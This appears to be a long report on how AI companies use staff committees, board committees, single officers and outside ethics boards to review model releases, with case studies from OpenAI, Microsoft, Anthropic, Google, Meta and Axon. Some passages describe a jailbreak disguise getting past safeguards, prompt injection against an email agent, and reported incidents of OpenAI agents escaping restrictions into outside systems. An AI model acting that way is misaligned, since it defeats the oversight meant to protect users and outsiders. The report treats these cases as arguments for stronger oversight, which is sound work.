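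In both accounts, software handles the routine cases and people handle the exceptions. The accounts differ on how many serious cases will pass as routine. Software applies rules consistently, even on a busy day, but it relies on information from the product team, and a team that hasn't noticed a risk won't mention it in a questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that some streamlining could help, but that the quality of reviews would suffer if the company pushed it too far.

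Meta went further in October 2025, when it cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team as it automated most of its manual assessments, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Michel Protti, the executive who announced the cuts, described the new system in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. He writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases AI makes a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. Meta wants manual work to become "the fallback — not the default".

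The software also scans proposals and code while engineers are still writing them, when problems are easier to fix than in a review the week before launch. Protti describes the new process as faster and more accurate, but gives no figures for how many risks it misses or how often the experts overrule it.

Meta could find out by having people review a random sample of the automated cases without seeing the software's answer. If Meta automated 18,000 reviews a year and the software missed a serious problem in 1% of them, there would be 180 missed problems, and a sample of 500 reviews would turn up about five. If Meta checks only the cases the software flags, it may never find any of them. The 2026 settlement requires an independent auditor to check Meta's commitments on teenage safety and publish summaries of the findings, which could expose some failures in that area.

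## Review by committees of company staff

A company that doesn't want the business unit to decide alone can send its model to a staff committee. A lawyer, a security specialist and an engineer from another team are likely to notice different problems. NVIDIA requires a committee's approval for its riskiest models, and several other AI companies have similar bodies. These committees differ widely in what they review and whether their decisions are binding.

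### How a review runs

A review begins with a submission from the product team, so someone first has to decide which models need a review. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions about a planned generative AI product, and an automated system then directs them to the requirements that apply. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether a model falls under the company's Preparedness Framework. This makes it harder for a team to avoid a review by arguing that its model is exempt, although the group still has to be told about the model.

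The team then sends its evidence. OpenAI's group receives a Capabilities Report with the test results and, for a model that crosses a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the remaining risk, and any important gaps in the information. At the imagined company, it would include the six useful answers about dangerous biology that got past the safeguards.

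Next, the committee questions the team. Suppose the testers disguised their requests in 40 different ways, tried each disguise ten times, and got six useful answers, all with the same disguise. The failure rate across all 400 requests is 1.5%, but that disguise works 60% of the time, and anyone who learns it can use it again. A committee that sees only the total would miss this. Its members may also lack the knowledge to ask about it, so OpenAI's group can seek opinions from independent experts in fields such as biology.

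The committee then deliberates, preferably without the product team in the room. The voting rule can greatly affect how many launches it blocks. Suppose each of seven members would object to one launch in ten, independently of the others. The committee would block about 52% of launches if every member had to consent, but only about 0.3% if blocking took a majority. Real members hear the same evidence and often agree, so the gap would be smaller, but the voting rule could still make the same seven people very strict or very lenient. At OpenAI, the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. This prevents deadlock, but it makes a record of the other members' views more important, because the chair may disagree with most of them.

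There are four possible results:

- **Approve.** The committee accepts the six answers as a tolerable residual risk, and the launch goes ahead.
- **Approve with conditions.** The company may launch once engineers have blocked the successful disguise, and only to customers whose identity it has checked.
- **Ask for more tests.** Testers spend two more weeks looking for other disguises, and the committee meets again.
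- **Refuse.** The company keeps the model to itself unless the team comes back with a substantially different proposal.

Approval with conditions needs the most follow-up. The committee has probably moved on to other cases by the time the engineers report that they have blocked the disguise. It should name someone outside the team to check the work before launch, so that the team doesn't judge its own compliance.

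### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI sends the group every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only its own staff will use the agent. It also sends the group smaller updates if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. A release can skip this process if an existing Safeguards Report already covers its risks.

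OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the members of its Safety Advisory Group as internal safety leaders from across the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair to renewable one-year terms. According to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company put all its safety governance under the group in a reorganisation. The chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. A spokesperson said the one-year terms were meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. With terms this short, a member who opposes a launch may also soon need the leadership's support to stay on.

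After reviewing the safeguards, OpenAI's group can recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones or different conditions for release. OpenAI doesn't list simply withholding a model as an option, and it wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This approach suits faults that engineers can fix, but it is less suitable when no known safeguard would make a model acceptable, because the group would have to keep asking for protection that nobody can build.

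The group also considers what other companies have already released. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. The group may have to judge a competitor's safeguards from public evidence, which is much harder than judging OpenAI's own.

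The group's recommendations don't bind OpenAI. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, accepts the residual risk and decides whether to release the model, and can reject the group's advice or decide without its participation. OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by delaying it. A deadline would also serve the reasonable aim of preventing endless delay. For example, the leadership could be free to act alone only if the group hasn't answered within ten days. OpenAI's rule goes further because it lets the leadership decide before the group has had a chance to answer. The board can still reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it.

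The group's main source of influence may be the written record. OpenAI documents its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An executive who ignored a warning would risk having to explain that decision to the staff. OpenAI has also committed to publishing its own reasons for major releases, but the list of what it will publish does not include the group's recommendation.

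When OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to the same decision rules and adds that the committee's recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a model's risk. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, relays a Financial Times report from August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and moved the work into other groups. That team had supplied the committee with evidence by testing whether models could help with biological attacks or cyberattacks. The committee can continue without the team, but the quality of its advice depends on the tests it receives, so it matters whom the testers now report to.

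### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft's reviewers look at less extreme harms. A product needs a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. A system that helps decide which patients get care first would qualify, although it would fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing, teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI of such uses and take additional governance steps.

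The office has a dedicated team for these cases. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, its members have backgrounds in fields including engineering, cybersecurity, social science and law. For complex cases, they can consult a panel of specialists from elsewhere in the company, for example in human rights or privacy. Having a dedicated team avoids a common problem with committees, whose members may have to fit reviews around their main jobs.

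A review ends with requirements for the product team, which often go beyond Microsoft's general rules. For example, reviewers of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report, were concerned that it might include findings the radiologist had not made. To meet their requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and blocked drafts from being added to a patient's record until the radiologist had reviewed and signed them.

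Microsoft first tried the tool on 40,000 reports from more than 100 radiologists. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits. These figures are better evidence that the tool is useful than that it is safe. A tired radiologist might accept a wrong draft unchanged, and the main safeguard relies on the same radiologist to catch the mistake.

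In 2026, Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send a user's emails and manage their calendar, went through the same process. The reviewers worried that someone could trick the agent with instructions hidden in a web page or document, so the product team made Cowork ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. That exception could be large, since a user who writes "deal with my inbox" may not realise how much they have allowed. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March and more widely in June, which gave the company time to find such problems.

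How far product teams must follow the reviewers' conclusions is less clear. Microsoft calls the results "requirements", and its case studies describe teams carrying them out. But it also describes the reviewers' work as guidance and counselling, and doesn't explain who decides if a product team objects. Outright refusal of a project seems possible. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company said in 2023 it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates still make the release decision for its most capable models.

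### What Microsoft's case counts can show

Microsoft publishes more figures about its reviews than most AI companies. In 2024, its product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance before release. Microsoft gave no total for Sensitive Uses cases that year, but said that 77% of them involved generative AI. It reported nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases for the year from July 2025 to June 2026. That year accounted for almost a quarter of the more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses cases since 2019.

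More than 30% of the recent Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar forms of autonomy. Nearly 30% were products Microsoft was building for particular customers. About a fifth of those, or roughly 28 cases, were in healthcare and life sciences.

The case counts show that teams use the process and that its workload is heavy. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team receives about nine cases a week, and the wider review network receives about ten generative AI cases each working day. At that rate, most reviews must be fairly quick or run in parallel, and a committee that met once a month could not keep up. Microsoft can also use the breakdown by type to see where it needs more expertise.

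Neither report states how many products the reviewers refused, delayed or changed. The published total would be the same whether they had imposed new requirements in 400 of the 450 cases or in four. In different places, Microsoft describes its figure of nearly 2,500 as cases that teams submitted, reviews that it conducted, and releases that it assessed. Taken literally, this would mean that no team ever withdrew a submission before its review. The wording is probably just loose, but outsiders can't use it to work out how many products failed.

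It is also unclear why the number of generative AI cases nearly doubled between the two periods. Microsoft may have built more products, broadened its rules, or become better at making teams submit their work. The counts also leave out any product that should have been reviewed but wasn't. Microsoft could inform readers far better by publishing how many cases ended in each of the four possible results, which would not require naming any products.

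### Committees at G42, Google DeepMind and IBM

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board. When the company announced its safety framework, it named four people as the board's leaders: its general counsel, its chief responsible AI officer, and the heads of its responsible AI and technology risk teams. None of these jobs involves running a product unit, so the four should have less at stake in any one launch than a business-unit head. But if only these four vote, the board needs a rule for breaking ties.

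G42 gives its board oversight of model compliance and safety protocols. This could mean that the board approves each model before release, or that it checks afterwards whether staff followed the rules. G42 has promised annual transparency reports, and it could clarify the board's role by listing in them which releases the board approved, changed or stopped.

Google DeepMind has divided the work between two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In its 2024 technical report on the Gemini 1.5 models, Google said that the first council reviews results from tests run by staff outside the model's development team. The testers keep their questions from the developers,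 who therefore can't train the model to pass. The council then "informs" release decisions, which suggests its role is advisory.

The councils appear to have more power over the most dangerous models. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a critical capability could go on general release only after a corporate governance body found the case for its safety adequate. The framework named the two councils and a Google-wide compliance council as examples of such bodies but did not specify which had to approve. A team could therefore choose the most lenient body, as with Meta's two possible approvers, so a company copying this arrangement should assign each kind of risk to one council. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.0, which METR includes in its comparison of frameworks.

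IBM's AI Ethics Board covers the company's products, research and policies. Its members come from several departments, and a committee of senior executives oversees it. Each business unit has "focal points", employees who look for ethical problems in its projects, handle low-risk cases themselves and refer the rest to the board. IBM describes the board as part of a central decision-making process, which implies that units must follow its decisions. The focal points save the board time and know their projects well. However, they work in the units whose projects they assess, and the board may never learn of a risky project if a focal point classes it as low-risk.

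### One officer instead of a committee

A company can also give the reviewer's job to one person. At Anthropic, this person is the Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI notes that every version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from 2023 until the 2026 rewrite included the post. The second version of the policy let staff report possible breaches to the officer anonymously. The officer and the chief executive jointly made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient for release.

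A single officer can decide as quickly as a unit's head, is as clearly accountable, and learns from every case. But nobody else can catch what the officer misses, and anyone who wants a launch has to persuade only one person, so the choice of officer matters a lot. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models as well as almost anyone, but he also helped lead the research that produced them.

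Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows both the value and the limits of internal checking. The company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, according to the results on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic itself decided how much its lapses mattered and how long the new interval would be.

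Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy, which suggests that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve releases together, without a committee vote.

The approvers' decision has changed more clearly. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied each level of capability to required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not provide them. It now publishes Risk Reports with its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. Approvers who once checked a model against required safeguards now have to weigh benefits against dangers, and honest people could easily disagree about the result. This gives approvers more discretion, which makes their independence more important.

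Anthropic aims to have independent experts review its Risk Reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also expanded the channels through which employees can report breaches of the policy, which matters most when a complaint concerns the officer. These checks may expose a bad decision, but the outside experts review reports rather than approve releases.

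### Meta's chatbot rules

Approval from several departments and a senior ethics officer doesn't guarantee a good result. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's AI chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

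Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with the company's policies, but they had passed a multi-department approval process of the kind meant to catch such errors.

The list of approvers doesn't show what went wrong. Perhaps nobody noticed a few passages in such a long document, or each department read only the parts about its own area. Either way, Meta could have made one person responsible for checking everything that concerned children, and shown the approvers the most troubling examples first. If a reviewer noticed the passages but deferred to colleagues, reviewers needed the power to block the document. If the approvers read the passages and thought them acceptable, Meta needed different approvers.

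The mistake was also in a set of general rules, which can do more damage than one bad release decision. A committee that later checked a chatbot against those rules could have seen it reply romantically to a child and concluded that it was working as intended. Staff committees should therefore sometimes review the standards they apply, ideally with people who did not help write them.

One failure does not show how often such reviews fail, since it is rarely reported when a committee removes a bad rule. But it does mean that a list of the departments that signed is weak evidence of safety without a record of what each one checked.

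### The bodies and their powers

| Body | What reaches it | Who sits on it | Does its word bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Frontier models and other releases that might cross a danger threshold | Safety leaders chosen by the company's leadership | No; the chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team | Products that could affect life opportunities, safety or human rights | Specialists from several fields, with a wider panel for complex cases | It sets requirements, but who settles disputes is unclear |
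| G42's Frontier AI Governance Board | Frontier models | Led by four senior legal, risk and responsible AI staff | It has oversight; its power to refuse a release is unclear |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Projects and models, including those with critical capabilities | Senior staff | Yes for critical capabilities under the February 2025 framework; otherwise apparently advisory |
| IBM's AI Ethics Board | Higher-risk projects referred by business units | Staff from several departments | Apparently yes, under the oversight of senior executives |
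| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Release decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy | One senior employee | Yes, jointly with the chief executive under the previous policy, and apparently still |

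## Board committees and outside ethics boards

Members of a staff committee often work for the same executives who want to release the model, so they may feel pressure to approve it. To reduce that pressure, a company can give the review to a board committee, whose directors have legal power over the executives, or to an outside ethics board, whose members mostly work elsewhere. OpenAI has a board committee and an outside advisory council. Google and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, each set up an outside board that publicly collapsed.

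### Five choices in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues set out five choices for a company that wants an ethics board: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources. Most of these choices also arise for a committee of directors.

An outside ethics board might advise the directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethical principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases lets the board act before harm occurs, but takes time and technical skill. A general review of risk management is most useful at a company without internal auditors, because internal auditors already do much of this work. An engineer who finds a serious flaw may trust an independent board more than they would trust a manager who wants to launch, though a board that handles the report badly could make matters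 worse.

A board's legal structure affects what its members know and what they can safely say. Employees on an internal board can get information easily, but management can dissolve the board, and members who oppose a launch may damage their careers. An external board under contract is more independent and can serve several companies, but it waits longer for information, and few companies will want to give up that much control. Meta put two legal entities between itself and the members of its Oversight Board. It funds a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the members.

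The first members matter most, because a bad choice can destroy the board before it does any work. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee usually choose them. The board can then choose its own new members, which prevents the company from gradually filling it with allies. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as misconduct, and the company should never be able to remove someone because it disliked a decision.

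Most of the boards studied had between 10 and 20 members. Larger boards can take more cases, while smaller ones agree more easily but are more affected by one member's conflict of interest. Members rarely work full-time. Axon's board held two official meetings a year and paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting, or $15,000 in a normal year. Members who work part-time for this pay can afford to resign in protest, but they don't have time to study every release.

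Voting rules also affect how much a board can do. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but a majority of those present is only four if seven attend. A board that needs too many votes may be unable to act. A board also needs the power to call its own emergency meetings, or the company can keep it from acting in time.

A contract can make an external ethics board's decisions binding on the company, although the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is a claim for breach of contract. The contract might let the company's directors override a decision by the same majority that made it. If eight of ten ethics board members voted to stop a launch, for example, 80% of the directors would have to vote to continue. A board without binding powers can still publish its advice, and its members can threaten to resign.

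Finally, a board needs money and information. A company that pays its board directly can use the payments to influence it, so Meta funded the Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance. The board's annual budget was $20 million. Management may also withhold bad news, deliver it late or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to compare several sources, such as internal auditors, trusted employees and outside experts. With its own budget, a board at the imagined company could pay someone to look for more disguises like the one that got six dangerous answers from the model, and would not have to rely on the product team's total.

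### How OpenAI's board committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced broader powers for it that September. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

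Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had left the committee, so he no longer helped review his own decisions.

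In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and appoints its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed not to object, on conditions that included several protections for the committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's conditions, and the California Department of Justice (2025) published its agreement with OpenAI.

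OpenAI's safety committee remains part of the nonprofit, and can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Those thresholds cover only a few extreme dangers. Kolter, who leads the committee, said in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that its work also included effects on users' mental health. The committee could therefore stop the release of a chatbot that harmed vulnerable users, even if the chatbot could not help anyone build a weapon.

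The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, called this a "critical foundational requirement". OpenAI must also tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement does not require the attorney general's consent.

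The separation is only partial. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have two directors, including the chair, who did not also sit on the company's board. The committee's other members could therefore be directors of the company whose releases they review.

### Approval, objection and staff

Under the California agreement, a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that a major launch must wait until the committee approves it, or that it goes ahead unless the committee objects. A 2–2 vote on the four-member committee, or a review still unfinished on launch day, would hold up the launch under the first rule but not under the second. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general, but the agreement does not spell out the contract's terms.

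Under either reading, the chief executive can decide to release a model, and the directors can still stop the release.

To use this power well, the committee needs people who can check the company's tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. The California agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, research and employees without charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Borrowed employees would know the models well, but they would return to jobs at the company, so the committee would probably need some outside testers too.

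In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI systems with human interests, and he later founded a nonprofit in the same field. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he must stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. If the four earlier members have stayed, the committee now has five members, which makes ties less likely.

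In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%. He said of the labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now," according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His appointment makes it more likely that someone on the committee will argue against a risky launch, although he may not persuade a majority.

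### Has the committee stopped a release?

OpenAI has confirmed at least one review. In 2024, the committee examined the test results for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether the model was ready for release. OpenAI did not report that the committee asked for any changes.

Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could request delays until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The lack of evidence is a fair reason to withhold trust, but it doesn't show that the committee is passive, because directors could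 have delayed several models in private and outsiders would see only a later launch date.

In September 2026, OpenAI released Astra, which it had classed as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The committee has the final decision on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, it either approved Astra or chose not to stop it, but its reasons are not public.

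Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026). It is unclear from that explanation whether the committee, the executives or the testers made the decision.

The committee's information also depends on whether employees feel able to speak. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access, and to set clear rules for working with them. OpenAI said the firings were not about safety concerns and accused the three of breaking its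 policies on sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right about the dismissals, directors who hear mainly from executives will struggle to learn of concerns that staff are afraid to raise.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but does not appear to vote on individual models. The second version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share a decision to proceed, and the evidence behind it, with the board and the trust before acting on it. The trustees could object, but the policy did not require their approval.

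The trustees' power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports also lets them get a second opinion from reviewers they have approved.

The trust's strongest power is choosing directors, who supervise the chief executive. Its best-known actions are appointments, such as that of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board in 2025. Trustees who thought the company was taking too much risk could choose more cautious directors, who could then overrule or replace the chief executive. That would probably take too long to stop a launch planned for next week, but executives who expect to need the directors' support may avoid a launch that the trustees would strongly oppose.

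### Google's external advisory council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in March 2019, failed before it could review anything. Its eight outside members were to advise the company on the ethics of AI and other new technologies, meet four times a year, and publish a summary of their discussions. The council had no power to stop a product.

Two appointments were controversial, and employees petitioned for changes. Much of the anger was at Kay Coles James, then president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

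Schuett and colleagues use the case of Google's council to argue for choosing the first members more carefully. A selection committee could have asked employees and outside groups about the candidates before the announcement. But a company that appoints only people its staff already like may end up with a board that shares the staff's blind spots. Google could have published why it chose each member and what expertise they brought, which would have given critics something more specific to dispute. A controversial member is also easier to defend once the council has done useful work.

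### Axon's board and the Taser drones

Axon's AI ethics board lasted much longer and, for a time, changed the company's decisions. It could study products, publish reports and make recommendations, which Axon was free to reject. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. Axon also supported laws to control the use of licence plate readers.

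The board then spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. Axon proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only when it might let them avoid firing a gun. A few weeks before the board broke up, it voted 8–4 against the trial. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked on controls for a responsible trial and began a public report.

On June 2, 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, linked to cameras with live surveillance. Axon's ethics board had never considered drones as a response to mass shootings. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said he had "begged" chief executive Rick Smith to consult the board before going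 public, as the board's operating principles required.

Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6. They wrote that they had accepted being "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but now had lost faith in the company. Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The resignations stopped the project after the vote had failed to, but the members could resign only once, and they lost their access to Axon's plans by doing so.

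The halt was temporary. In 2023, Axon said it still saw opportunities to put "less-lethal" weapons on robots, and it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. The company told The Markup that it was exploring the idea and had no Taser drone for sale.

By then Axon had set up a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. Axon describes it as independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports appeared to be gone. Axon did not answer directly when asked whether the new council was advising on the drones.

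One of the old board's clearest successes came in 2019, when Axon agreed with the board that it should not put facial recognition on body cameras. But in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 names. Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert review.

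A company can have good reasons to change its mind after six years, especially if the technology has become more accurate. But Axon's old board could have examined those reasons and published a view before the cameras were used on the street. A promise made on a board's advice is weaker if the company can dissolve the board and reconsider the promise alone. A company could agree in advance to publish an independent review before reversing such a promise.

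### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI's council on well-being and AI has even less formal power than Axon's board had. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (October 14, 2025) describes a group of outside researchers and other experts who advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had earlier said that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

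Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. In January 2026, the council objected to the feature and warned that users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot or face a greater risk of suicide. Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* describes the objection as unanimous, but it is a weaker source than the Journal, and OpenAI has not published the council's advice.

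OpenAI planned to allow only text at launch. A spokesperson described the likely output to the Journal as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The text-only limit would not have addressed the council's main worry, because people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone.

In early March, OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely but said it was still coming. It said that it wanted to work on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. The council may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI could have postponed the feature for these other reasons alone.

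The council also works on less contentious features. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes the council's help with a tool that lets adults name a trusted contact. Advisers can usefully help design a feature that everyone wants, but their advice is harder to accept when they oppose one the chief executive has already announced, because he would have to reverse himself in public. OpenAI could have made better use of the council by asking its opinion before the announcement.

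### A separate board for models used only inside the company

Most of these bodies deal with products that customers will use. But an AI company may use a powerful model internally for months before release, for example to write code or run experiments, and some models may never go on sale. If only a launch triggers a review, that internal use may get no independent scrutiny.

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed that AI companies set up a separate board to oversee how they use their own models internally. The board would work alongside a technical team that monitors the models. The paper came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Because the board is a proposal, it has no record of decisions to judge.

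The need for some kind of oversight has become clearer since then. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) mentions a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions and got into outside computer systems without the researchers' knowledge. Such an agent may harm outsiders even if the company has never sold it.

Existing bodies cover some internal use. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews certain agents that only employees will use, and the board committee oversees safety practices in both development and deployment. But the committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which does little when the company plans to use a model only internally.

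A board for internal use would therefore need different triggers for review. It could review a model before employees first give it internet access, let it change the company's own code, or let it run for days without supervision. At the imagined company, engineers might want the new model to help train its successor while the release committee is still asking about the six dangerous answers. The board could allow this on computers with no outside connection and require a new review before anyone removes that limit.

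A separate board would add another set of meetings, and it might disagree with the release committee about the same model. A smaller company could give both jobs to one body if the rules let that body stop internal use as well as a launch. Either way, the members would need direct contact with the people monitoring the model, because an agent can cause damage long before the next scheduled meeting.

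## Testing whether a reviewer is independent

NVIDIA and Axon have both described review bodies as independent even though their own employees sit on them or lead them. An outsider can't tell from the label how such a body would act if it disapproved of a launch. Eight narrower questions are easier to answer, because the answers are usually in a contract, an organisation chart or a calendar.

### Eight questions about a reviewer

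The first things to check are who appoints the reviewer and who can remove them. If committee members serve one-year terms, a company can usually let a troublesome member's term run out instead of firing them. Anyone checking can read the rules on removal, then look for members who left soon after an objection.

A reporting line doesn't always show whether a reviewer is independent. A risk officer may formally report to the board while a product executive sets the officer's budget and writes their annual appraisal. The appraisal probably matters more from day to day than the formal reporting line.

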